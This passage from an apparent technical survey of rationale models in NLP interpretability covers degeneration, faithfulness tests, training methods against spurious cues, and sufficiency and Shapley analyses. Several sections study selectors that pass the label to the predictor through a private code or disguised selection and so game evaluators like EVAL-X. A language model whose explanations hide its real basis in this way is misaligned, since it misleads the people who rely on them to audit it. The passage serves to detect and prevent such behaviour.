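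Training can make a slight imbalance worse. If the selector shows full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as evidence that a review is positive. The selector then lowers the error by showing them in more of the positive reviews, which makes them more reliable evidence. But the selector can reach a 90:10 split only if it can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so a correlation this strong means that the selector has done the classifying.

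Liu and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on beer reviews labelled for smell, using a version of the data from which Lei and colleagues had removed known correlations. Liu's team trained a selector to keep about 10% of the words, without rewarding it for helping the predictor, so its choice was effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A model trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so Liu's team concludes that the fragments contained little real evidence.

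This experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the table. The 95% did not carry over to validation reviews. Nothing rewarded the selector for treating positive and negative reviews differently, so the predictor had probably memorised accidental patterns in the training fragments. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor readily learns from meaningless text, which the feedback between selector and predictor needs in order to start, but not that a selector has created a correlation that holds for new reviews. The 58% may also understate how much evidence the fragments contained, because the full-text model had not been trained on fragments.

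### Testing the rationale on an independent predictor

If the selector and predictor share a private code, a predictor trained without the selector should not be able to decode it. Jethani and colleagues therefore trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with randomly hidden features. It learns to predict the label from any subset of the features, but is not trained on the selector's choices. On the single pixels that L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

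The evaluator must not learn from the selector's output. Jethani and colleagues point out that a new predictor trained on the rationales can learn the same code. FRESH trains its predictor this way, so training the selector and predictor separately does not by itself remove the problem.

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies the idea to fact-checking. Holvoet defines a model's degree of unfaithfulness as

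$$u = \text{acc}(m_p) - \text{acc}(m^*)$$

where both accuracies are for the same rationales, $m_p$ is the model's own predictor, and $m^*$ is a predictor that did not train with the selector. For $m^*$, Holvoet used a BERT model trained on full texts.

The main experiment used FEVER claims with balanced labels and a version of Paranjape's model that selects individual words. Unlike the fact-checkers in the previous section, this model had to select words from the claim as well as the document, and the predictor received only the selected words. Holvoet then penalised the selector for every word it took from the claim. Nobody can tell whether a document supports a claim without knowing the claim, and a BERT model trained on the documents alone got 56% of the test labels right. But among the penalised models that selected 10% of the words, the best got 80% right while selecting nothing from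 the claim. On validation data, its own predictor scored 82%, while full-text BERT scored 49% on the same words.

The choice of words must therefore have given the predictor some information about the claim, though not necessarily a finished verdict. For the claim that Harris Jayaraj is Indian, a penalised model selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document. Three of these words match the claim, so the selector may have passed on the result of a comparison and left the verdict to the predictor. Holvoet looked for a consistent code in the rationales and did not find one.

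The penalty forced the model into this behaviour, but some models also learned it without the penalty. Across 14 ordinary training runs, the selector kept anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim. Some of the models that kept only 2% to 4% still got 75% to 77% of the test labels right. The runs differed only in their random starting values and in whether they selected 10% or 20% of the words, so a developer cannot assume that a design that behaved well in one run will behave well in the next.

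Results on MultiRC were much less clear. Models that selected nothing from the question or the proposed answer got 60% and 64% of the test labels right, not far above the 57% that Glockner and colleagues reported for always giving the more common label.

An independent predictor may do badly on an honest rationale because it has never learned to read fragments, which would produce a gap even if the selector encoded nothing. EVAL-X reduces this problem by training on random subsets. More seriously, an independent predictor can miss a decision that the selector made from hidden text. Any predictor will read "disappointed" as negative, along with the three most negative words in Zheng's disguised model. In the three-coin example, an independent predictor that sees *a* will guess that the label equals *a* and be right 90% of the time. The model's own predictor is right equally often, so the gap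 is zero even though the selector has hidden *c*.

A selector optimised for the test can still encode the label. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, report two simple ways of encoding the label that get the best possible scores from EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues prove that the optimum does not encode the label when the score is the expected log-probability under an ideal evaluator. But they also show that when a selector may display only one feature, a selection that encodes the label can outscore one that does not. Their measure, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty based on how much information the selector's choice gives about the label beyond the selected values. We calculate this information as 0.15 bits in the three-coin example and 0.53 bits in the punctuation example. It is zero if and only if the selection does not encode the label.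 For real text, the probabilities needed to calculate it must be estimated, which is much harder than working them out in the three-coin example.

A more direct way to test a single decision is to edit the text the selector left out. If changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" there changes the answer, the displayed word was not the whole basis for it. The test also works when the selector uses punctuation as a code for the label, because it must still get the label from the text. If several passages are each sufficient for the answer, the edit has to change all of them at once.

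### Training against hidden decisions

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent degeneration by adding a third part, a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. If the selector shows only a full stop, the real evidence is still in the rest of the review and the complement predictor will do well. The selector therefore pays a penalty unless the complement predictor's loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ exceeds the ordinary predictor's loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ by a margin *h*:

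$$\mathcal{L}_g = \max\{\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\ 0\}$$

This pushes the selector to include all the evidence, so it suits documents with several sufficient passages better than a rule that stops after finding one. For the Crawford document, the rationale would have to include both R1 and R2.

But Zheng and colleagues note that a selector can show all the evidence along with its cue of one or two opening words, and the predictor can then use only the cue. The extra evidence makes the rationale look better and the problem harder to notice. The complement predictor also fails to detect the problem in the three-coin example, but for a different reason. When the selector shows *a*, the label does not depend on *b*, so the two remaining coins give no information about the label.

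Yu and colleagues also proposed a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose the rationale. They acknowledge that this makes degeneration worse without the complement predictor, because the selector only has to encode a label it already has. For one negative beer review, the selector without the complement predictor chose ". looks", "no" and "no", while the full model chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

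Jethani and colleagues prevented the predictor from learning the code. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor trains only on random selections, and the selector has to find features that this predictor can use. REAL-X's accuracy on the digits was 93.8%, and EVAL-X still got 86.7% right from the selected pixels. They also tested REAL-X on artificial data in which one feature decides which of the others matter, as *c* does in the three-coin example. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the three methods that train both parts together did so in only 24% to 62% of cases. The comparison allowed several features per selection. With a strict limit of one, the selector would still have had to leave out a relevant feature.

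Liu and colleagues instead look for the code and train the predictor to ignore it. They add an attacker, a second selector that picks words from the same text to make the predictor give the wrong answer. With two labels, it minimises

$$H\big(1 - y,\ m_p(a(x) \odot x)\big)$$

where *a(x)* is the attacker's mask and *H* is the cross-entropy. If the predictor treats a full stop as a positive sign, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and change the answer. If the predictor responds only to real praise, the attacker will find nothing useful in a review without any. The correction is an extra loss that trains the predictor to give both labels a probability of 0.5 whenever it sees the attacker's selection:

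$$H\big([0.5,\ 0.5],\ m_p(a(x) \odot x)\big)$$

The obvious risk is that the attacker will find real praise in a negative review, so that the predictor learns to ignore praise. Liu and colleagues calculate how much damage this could do. Let $P_1$ be how often a kind of praise occurs in positive reviews and $P_0$ how often it occurs in negative ones. If the selector always shows the praise in positive reviews and the attacker always shows it in negative ones, the predictor's probability for "positive" settles at

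$$1 - \frac{P_0}{2(P_1 + P_0)}$$

This is 1 if the praise never occurs in negative reviews and 0.75 if it is equally common in both. The predictor becomes less confident but still gives the right answer, as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

In tests on beer reviews, the attacker very often changed the answers of Lei's model, and the correction reduced the attacker's success rate to about 50%. Liu and colleagues take the high rate as proof that the predictor had learned trivial patterns. Some of those successes may have come from real but contrary opinions, since a reviewer can like a beer's look and dislike its taste. The extra loss also trains for roughly this drop to 50%.

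The correction also improved agreement with annotators in all 12 comparisons with Lei's model on beer and hotel reviews, by between 0.9 and 13.6 points of F1. When the model selected about 10% of each beer review, agreement rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for look, from 63.7 to 66.6 for smell and from 58.7 to 62.0 for taste and feel in the mouth. Each result comes from a single random starting point, which matters because Holvoet's runs varied so much. Agreement measures plausibility, so Zheng's disguised model would do well on it.

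Several other methods, including A2R (Yu and others, 2021), add a component that reads the full text. In BERT results that Liu and colleagues quote from another paper, A2R's agreement on the three beer tasks was 2.2 to 5.9 points higher than that of Lei's model. Holvoet also used a full-text model for correction, adding a loss for any difference between that model's output and the predictor's output on the same rationale. The table shows the average degree of unfaithfulness on FEVER in percentage points.

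| Training | 10% of words selected | 20% of words selected |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 21 | 11 |
| with a penalty for selecting the claim | 25 | 29 |
| with a loss for differing from the full-text model | 8 | 3 |

Accuracy stayed about the same. The loss directly optimizes what the measure scores, so the improvement shows that the selector mostly stopped using a private code, but it doesn't show that the selector stopped making the decision. The next section covers methods against cues that are already in the data.

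### Selecting before or after predicting

Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution is to let the model decide first. Their predict-select-verify design has the predictor read the full text *x* and give its answer. A selector then proposes a rationale, and the system accepts it only if the same predictor gives the same answer from the rationale alone:

$$m_p(h \odot x) = m_p(x)$$

where *h* is the selector's mask. The selector cannot influence the answer, because the predictor has already given it. The model also loses no accuracy, whereas the select-then-predict models that Jacovi and Goldberg compare made between 3% and 90% more errors on SST-2 than similar models that read the full text.

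The guarantee is narrower than users may assume. If the system displays R1 for the Crawford claim, R1 is enough for the predictor to answer "supports", but the predictor may have used R2 when it read the whole document. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and say that the rationale need not include all the evidence the predictor considered. The check also means very little for classifier C, which answers from the claim's wording, so every sentence in the document would pass, including irrelevant ones.

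Zheng and colleagues argue that selection should come before the decision. They want the selector to gather all the relevant evidence, whichever answer it supports, and leave the decision to the predictor. A selector that has already made the decision can select only the evidence that supports it. More broadly, they argue that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is no better than accepting an answer without any explanation.

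They also object that a predictor may respond arbitrarily to text with most of the words hidden, because such text differs from its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by adding randomly masked texts to that data. The larger question of how far to trust scores on masked inputs comes up again with methods that search for sufficient subsets.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that a selector could provide an honest summary if it had no access to the task, but they say that no current model has this property. Zheng and colleagues do not offer such a selector, and their experiments show how hard it is to check what an existing one does. Until someone builds one, predict-select-verify has the advantage that we can test its claim on each input. The display should then say that the model gives the same answer from this sentence alone, not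 that it gave the answer because of this sentence.

Many rationales may pass the check, and some are useless. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a long, mixed review of a book holder for which the selector shows only the word "nice". To get more informative rationales, they suggest asking why the model chose one label instead of another. The user marks a passage that seems to support the other label. If the predictor outputs that label from the passage alone, the system searches for the smallest addition that restores the original label.

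They tried an automatic version on a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones, which a BERT model had classified as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model labelled the story correctly. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the error. This gives a developer three words to investigate. But each was tested with the rest of the headline hidden, so we still don't know which of them the model relied on when it read the whole story.

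## Training a classifier to avoid spurious cues

The selector creates some spurious cues, such as the full stop in Liu and colleagues' example. Others are in the data before training begins, such as the correlation between taste and smell scores in beer reviews. A select-then-predict classifier that predicts the smell score from a sentence about taste may well display that sentence. The rationale would be faithful, but the classifier would be using evidence about the wrong aspect of the beer. Several research groups have tried to train classifiers not to rely on such cues.

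### Why the usual objective cannot recognise a cue

Most select-then-predict classifiers look for the text that has the most mutual information with the label:

$$\max_{m} \; I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z), \qquad Z = m \odot X$$

Here *m* is the selector's mask, which must keep the selection *Z* short. *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the label, and *H(Y|Z)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know *Z*. Minimising the predictor's cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising *H(Y|Z)*, because *H(Y|Z)* is the lowest loss any predictor can reach.

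*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this objective fails. The task is to predict whether a beer's smell score is positive. The comments on smell determine the score, apart from some noise. The reviewer's overall verdict depends on the score. The comments on taste match the smell comments and the verdict when those two agree, and are random when they don't.

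| Text shown to the predictor | Chance that a favourable comment means a positive score | Mutual information with the score |
|---|---|---|
| smell | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| overall verdict | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| taste | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| smell and overall verdict | 0.99 if both are favourable | 0.74 bits |

The three parts are exactly tied, so the objective does not favour the comments on smell. The last row, which we calculated from the same probabilities, shows a further problem. A selector that can show two parts does better by adding a cue to the real evidence than by showing the evidence alone.

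### Comparing environments

Chang and colleagues divide the training data into groups, which they call environments, and look for text that predicts the label equally well in all of them. Suppose that in a second group, 60% of the beers have favourable smell comments instead of 50%. A favourable smell comment still means a positive score with probability 0.9, but the corresponding probability rises to 0.926 for the overall verdict and to 0.912 for taste, which shows that the verdict and taste are spurious cues.

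Their method, INVRAT, turns this into a training procedure:

1. The selector picks some text from each review.
2. One predictor receives only this text. Another also receives the name of the group.
3. Both predictors learn to predict the label, with losses $\mathcal{L}_i$ (without the group) and $\mathcal{L}_e$ (with it).
4. The selector learns to minimise $\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda\, h(\mathcal{L}_i - \mathcal{L}_e)$, where *h* is an increasing function and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

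If knowing the group improves the prediction, the selected text must relate to the label differently across groups, so training penalizes the selector. The method assumes that the real evidence relates to the label in the same way in every group, while the cue does not.

Chang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, adding a comma or a full stop to the start of each sentence. In the training data, commas mostly marked positive reviews and full stops mostly marked negative ones. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other. In the test data they reversed the link, so the mark matched only 10% or 30% of the time. Lei's model selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and got 72.3% of the labels right. INVRAT never selected it and got 87.1% right. A classifier that used only the punctuation would have scored about 20%, so Lei's model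 must also have used real evidence.

This test favoured INVRAT in two ways. First, the groups differed in the very feature the method had to reject. We calculate that knowing the group gives a predictor that sees only the punctuation about 0.05 bits of extra information, compared with about 0.002 bits for one that sees only the overall verdict in the beer example. A difference of 0.002 bits is enough in theory but would be hard to learn from in practice. Second, Chang and colleagues chose the training settings on validation data in which the punctuation carried no information about the label, and a developer who doesn't know the cue can't prepare such data.

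On real beer reviews, they formed the groups by how well a beer's other scores predicted the score in question. They trained on the reviews with the strongest correlations and validated on those with weaker ones. When the models selected 20 words for appearance, INVRAT's agreement with annotators was 53.5 F1, compared with 12.3 for Lei's model and 14.5 for Yu's model with a complement predictor. Their validation accuracies were 81.3%, 77.7% and 82.6% respectively, so Yu's model was slightly more accurate than INVRAT despite selecting mostly the wrong text. On smell, INVRAT was only level with Yu's model when both selected 10 words.

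Chang and colleagues say that their method can exclude a cue without knowing its pattern in advance. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) objects that dividing the data requires prior knowledge of the cues. Both are partly right, because the developer doesn't need to know which words are the cue but does need to divide the data into groups in which the cue's reliability differs. For FEVER, where the cues come from annotators' habits, grouping claims by annotator might work, but it wouldn't exclude cues from habits that all the annotators share.

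### Adjusting for a common cause

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, try to avoid spurious cues without using environments. In one example, a court case, a defendant punched a man during a quarrel, and the man hit his head and died despite the defendant's attempt to revive him. The right charge is manslaughter, but a classifier may answer "intentional homicide" because that charge is more common and often appears with words about violence. The selector may then ignore the words that indicate negligence.

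In their analysis, a confounder *C*, meaning a common cause, influences both the text *X* and the choice of rationale *R*. Their method, Inter-RAT, uses a standard technique called backdoor adjustment:

$$P(R \mid X) = \sum_c P(R \mid X, c)\,P(c \mid X) \qquad\qquad P(R \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(R \mid X, c)\,P(c)$$

The left side is ordinary selection, in which the text affects how much weight each value of the confounder gets. The right side gives each value its overall frequency instead. Suppose the selector picks the words about violence with probability 0.9 if the charge is homicide and 0.3 if it is manslaughter. If the text makes homicide look 90% likely, ordinary selection picks those words with probability 0.84. If homicide accounts for 60% of all cases, the adjusted probability is 0.66. (These numbers are invented.)

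The adjustment requires knowing *C*, and Yue and colleagues use the set of labels as a partial substitute. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* objects that confounders usually can't be observed in the dataset. For example, a list of charges could not represent a court whose clerks have a distinctive writing style and whose judges are unusually severe.

### Judging a selection by the text it leaves out

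A cue need not predict the label as well as the real evidence does to cause trouble. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) includes an example with a hidden common cause, which we can think of as the general quality of a beer. The comments on appearance and on taste each match it with probability 0.9, and the appearance score matches the comments on appearance with probability 0.9. Favourable comments on taste then mean a positive appearance score with probability

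$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756$$

where 0.82 is the chance that the two sets of comments agree. Mutual information now favours the real evidence, at 0.53 bits against 0.20. But taste still earns far more than irrelevant text, which earns nothing. A selector that happens to start with taste may therefore settle there, and *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* blames such local optima for many failures in training.

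*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* uses the criterion that, once we know the selected text, the rest of the text should add no information about the label. The comments on appearance meet this criterion because the comments on taste add nothing further, but the comments on taste fail it because appearance still moves the label's probability to 0.9 or 0.1.

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* proposes treating spurious cues as noise. Its criterion scores a selection by how much the prediction changes when the selected text is removed. Removing the comments on appearance lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.756, but removing those on taste changes nothing because the comments on appearance are still there, so taste scores no higher than an irrelevant sentence.

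These two criteria treat the Crawford document differently. R1 passes the conditional independence test because R2 adds nothing once we know R1, and R2 passes because the reverse is also true. But removing R1 alone changes nothing, because R2 remains, so a removal criterion would treat each sentence as noise unless the selector picked both. That criterion suits a developer who wants exhaustive rationales but could badly mislead one who allows only one sentence.

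Both criteria also depend on how the cue came about. In Chang's example, the overall verdict results from the score, so it adds information even when we know the comments on smell. The SNLI workers likewise wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they already had. A cue that results from the label becomes redundant only if the real evidence fully determines the label.

### Keeping only the words that matter

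Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, require a causal rationale to have two properties. Non-spuriousness means that the selected features causally determine the label, and efficiency means that none of them is redundant. To measure both, they estimate the probability that a selected word is necessary and sufficient for the label, given the other selected words. For word *j*, the lower bound on this probability is

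$$\max\big[0,\; P(y \mid \text{selection}) - P(y \mid \text{selection with } j \text{ switched})\big]$$

Since *j* is a selected word, switching it means hiding it. During training, their method hides a random sample of the selected words one at a time, reruns the predictor each time, and rewards the selector when the probability of the correct label falls. The bound assumes that the text contains everything relevant to the label. To calculate the exact probability instead of a bound, they must also assume that a wrong selection never turns a wrong label into the right one.

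The method's weakness is that both probabilities come from the predictor. If the predictor has learned to rely on a comma, hiding the comma lowers the probability, so the comma gets a high score. The score correctly measures the comma's effect on the predictor, but the method requires its effect on the true label.

Redundant evidence causes a different problem here. If the selector shows both R1 and R2, hiding either one makes little difference, so each scores near zero. The method therefore favours showing only one, while the removal criterion favours showing both.

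Zhang and colleagues also added punctuation marks to beer reviews. The added mark matched the label 80% of the time in the training and validation data, but they left the test data unchanged. For each method, the table gives the percentage of added marks the method selected in the validation data and its percentage accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Smell: marks selected | Smell: accuracy | Mouthfeel and taste: marks selected | Mouthfeel and taste: accuracy |
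|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei's model | 97.4 | 79.0 | 55.7 | 72.0 |
| Paranjape's model | 97.6 | 80.2 | 23.2 | 75.2 |
| INVRAT | 40.3 | 84.0 | 7.2 | 76.5 |
| Zhang's method | 37.9 | 85.0 | 3.0 | 73.0 |

Zhang's method selected the fewest marks for both scores, but it still selected more than a third of them for smell. INVRAT selected almost as few for smell and was more accurate on the other score. INVRAT never selected the planted cue in Chang's own experiment but often did in this one, so a method that avoids a planted cue in one experiment may not do so in another.

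### Using annotations to find the cues

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, look for cues directly, using annotated rationales for 25% of the training examples. Their method is called SSR:

1. Train an ordinary select-then-predict model without annotated rationales.
2. Run it on the annotated examples. Wherever it selects at least three consecutive words that annotators did not mark, treat those words as a potential shortcut.
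3. Train the final predictor to give every label the same probability when it sees only a shortcut.
4. Share the network's weights between the annotated and unannotated examples, so that what it learns from the first affects the second.

In one negative film review, the first model selected a passage saying the film had "received a lukewarm response" on review sites. Yue and colleagues call this a shortcut because other people's opinions should not decide whether this reviewer liked the film. A variant trains a second network to imitate the internal representation of shortcuts, so the penalty also applies to examples without annotations. Yue and colleagues also create training examples by replacing the shortcuts with random or similar words.

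The definition in step 2 is risky when a document has several sufficient evidence sets. If annotators marked only R1 and the first model selected R2, SSR would train the predictor to treat R2 as meaningless. This could well happen in FEVER, where the annotation is incomplete. The rule also misses short cues, including "did not" and "failed to", which are among the strongest in FEVER.

Yue and colleagues compared many of these methods on ERASER's datasets. The table shows F1 scores on FEVER for the labels and for word-level agreement with annotators.

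| Method | Annotated rationales | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic select-then-predict model | none | 71.3 | 25.4 |
| Paranjape's model | none | 84.7 | 42.7 |
| INVRAT | none | 83.6 | 41.4 |
| Inter-RAT | none | 85.1 | 43.0 |
| the *D-Separation* method | none | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| basic model | 25% | 82.6 | 40.7 |
| SSR, best variant | 25% | 88.9 | 49.0 |
| Paranjape's model | 25% | 88.8 | 63.9 |

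Paranjape's model has no component for avoiding spurious cues, but the three methods designed to avoid them scored within two points of it on agreement with annotators. With a quarter of the annotations, its agreement was much higher than SSR's. A large gain over the basic model on this dataset is therefore not evidence that a method avoids spurious cues.

Yue and colleagues also trained on film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested on SST-2, which contains short extracts from professional reviews. Adding a quarter of the annotated rationales raised the basic model's F1 from 45.3 to 75.9, and SSR's best variant reached 83.5, so most of the improvement came from the annotations. The two datasets differ in length and style as well as in their cues, so the remaining improvement may have little to do with shortcuts.

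### Training full-text classifiers on human rationales

Many developers use a classifier that reads the whole text and add a second loss that compares its explanation with the annotated rationale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

A classifier can be trained to give explanations that match the words people marked. Researchers call this attention regularisation when the explanation consists of the model's attention weights. They hope the classifier will learn to rely on the marked words, but it can still read the rest of the text, so it could instead learn to produce a better-looking explanation without changing how it decides.

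Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that this can happen. They trained a RoBERTa-type model on film-review sentences and measured how often a marked word scored higher than an unmarked one, where chance is 50%. With attention in the top layer as the explanation, training on human rationales raised this figure from 35.6% to 78.6%. For the same classifiers, the figure rose only from 59.0% to 64.5% with another explanation method, ALTI, and stayed at about 58% with a third, DecompX. The training had changed the top layer and left the layers below it much as they were.

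Ferreira and colleagues forced a broader change by using an explanation that combines attention from all the layers and requiring its loss to be very low. The DecompX score, in the version that leaves out the final classification layer, then rose from 57.5% to 81.3%, indicating greater reliance on the marked words. But F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original test set and from 91.0 to 89.6 on longer film reviews. The milder training had raised F1 on those longer reviews to 93.1, mainly because fewer of the 15 training runs went badly, and there was little sign that it made the classifier rely more on the marked words.

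A rationale may not need to be good to improve a classifier. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared training with human rationales to training with the same number of random words, taken from outside the human rationale where possible. On sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, the random words often improved BERT and the newer, related DeBERTa about as much as the human rationales did. Explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that scores each word's contribution, did not become more like the human rationales. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra loss mostly adds noise and so reduces overfitting. When they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn, training with either human rationales or random words kept the models from memorising the training data.

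Human rationales did have an advantage when the data contained a strong cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, using exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They tested the models with the cue present, absent and reversed. For each model, the table shows F1 (out of 1) with one of the better loss functions when 75% of the training reviews contained the cue.

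| Model and training | Cue present | Cue absent | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human rationales | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, labels only | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Trained with human rationales, BERT learned much more about the real evidence and could use it when the cue was absent. But when the cue contradicted the evidence, BERT still followed the cue almost every time. Testing only without the cue would have made the training look successful. DeBERTa improved more when the cue contradicted the evidence, but it still did worse than guessing.

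It is also hard to predict which rationales will help. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested four small language models on six datasets. The results did not support their expectation that rationales with good sufficiency scores, which preserve the model's confidence when the rest of the text is removed, would be the most useful for training. Attention regularisation sometimes helped on new topics, but the effect varied with the task and the model. A good sufficiency score also did not mean that a model could easily learn to identify the words in the rationale. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects how much the rest of the text affects the prediction.

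### Agreement with annotators and tests that break the cue

Much of the evidence for these methods is agreement with annotated rationales, which measures plausibility. In a select-then-predict classifier, higher agreement shows that the predictor receives more of the right text, but not that the rationale is more faithful. Higher agreement shows even less in a full-text classifier, because Ferreira and colleagues more than doubled it for the top layer's attention while barely changing it for other explanations of the same model.

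Changing the cue in the test data gives more direct evidence of what a classifier relies on. The studies did this to different extents.

| Study | What differed in the test data |
|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | planted cue reversed; in beer reviews, natural correlations weakened |
| Zhang and colleagues | planted cue absent |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues | planted cue present, absent and reversed |
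| Yue and colleagues (SSR) | a different collection of reviews, with no particular cue changed |
| Ferreira and colleagues | different collections of reviews, with no particular cue changed |

The planted cues were all punctuation marks, which are easy to separate from real evidence. A cue such as "did not" is harder to separate because it is part of the claim's meaning. The selection methods in this section could keep misleading sentences away from a fact-checker's predictor, but they could not hide the claim's wording from it. Symmetric FEVER tests whether a fact-checker still depends on that wording.

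## Finding every subset that suffices for a trained classifier

Many trained classifiers read the whole document and can use any sentence in it. To find out which sentences matter, a developer can hide parts of the text and run the classifier again. But if several pieces of evidence each suffice, hiding them one at a time can make them all look unimportant.

### The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

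Let *f(x)* be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label on the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r) \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the fall in probability when we keep only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is the fall when we remove it. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness values both count in the rationale's favour. For methods that rank words instead of picking a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They offer these scores as a starting point and say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

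The table gives invented probabilities of the label "supports" for two classifiers that check the claim about Joan Crawford's four marriages. The claim is always visible, and we hide one or both of the sentences that support it.

| Visible sentences | Classifier for which either is enough | Classifier that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R1 only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| R2 only | 0.8 | 0.1 |
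| R1 and R2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the either-sentence classifier, removing R1 lowers the output by 0.1 and removing R2 leaves it unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. A developer who tried only single removals would conclude that neither sentence matters much, although together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For the classifier that needs both, removing R1 lowers the output by 0.8 and removing R2 lowers it by 0.7, so single removals reveal the evidence. A low comprehensiveness score is therefore ambiguous, as it was for Glockner's one-sentence model. The sufficiency scores help because keeping only R1 leaves the either-sentence classifier's output unchanged, and keeping only R2 lowers it by 0.1.

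Among Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, Carton and colleagues found one that contained two attacks, only one of which the annotators had marked. Keeping only the marked words left the classifier's confidence unchanged, and removing them lowered it by only 0.001. In an example from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with annotated rationales, the premise says a man sits on a couch, the hypothesis says he is laying down on it, and the annotators marked the two verbs. Removing the verbs lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.999, but keeping only the verbs lowered it by 0.998, so the classifier needed them together with other words.

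### Shapley values cannot tell the two classifiers apart

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint gain among the players. Here the players are sentences, and each one gets its average contribution over all the orders in which we could reveal them. With two sentences there are only two orders. For the either-sentence classifier, the values are

$$\phi_{R1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.8)\big] = 0.45 \qquad \phi_{R2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.9)\big] = 0.35$$

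These add up to 0.8, the full effect of the evidence, so Shapley values avoid the mistake that single removals make. But the classifier that needs both sentences has exactly the same values:

$$\phi_{R1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.2 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.1)\big] = 0.45 \qquad \phi_{R2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.1 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.2)\big] = 0.35$$

If R1 turns out to be an error and we delete it, one classifier still answers "supports" and the other does not. This difference does not show in the Shapley values. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about two words of praise in a film review. A user cannot tell from the Shapley values alone whether the model needs both words or one is redundant.

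Carton and colleagues offer a cheap way to detect the difference across a dataset. They delete random words from each rationale and track how both scores change as the rationale shrinks. We can imitate this by starting with R1 and R2 as the rationale and dropping one of them at random:

| Rationale | Either is enough: probability from rationale alone | Either is enough: fall when rationale is removed | Needs both: probability from rationale alone | Needs both: fall when rationale is removed |
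|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| one of them (average) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The shortened rationale is still sufficient but no longer comprehensive when the evidence is redundant, and still comprehensive but no longer sufficient when the parts depend on each other. Using RoBERTa, Carton and colleagues found redundancy in the annotated rationales for film reviews and personal attacks, and dependence in those for MultiRC, whose questions are supposed to need several sentences. The method only detects redundancy inside the rationale, so it would miss R2 if the annotators had marked only R1.

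### The sufficient input subsets algorithm

A more direct approach is to search for the subsets themselves. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, call a minimal subset that keeps the classifier's output at or above a threshold $\tau$ a sufficient input subset. Their algorithm needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Start with everything visible. Hide whichever part leaves the output highest, then do the same with what remains until everything is hidden. Record the order.
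2. Restore the parts in reverse order, starting with the one hidden last, until the output reaches $\tau$. The restored parts are one sufficient subset.
3. Put that subset aside permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other parts.
4. Stop when the remaining parts together no longer reach $\tau$.

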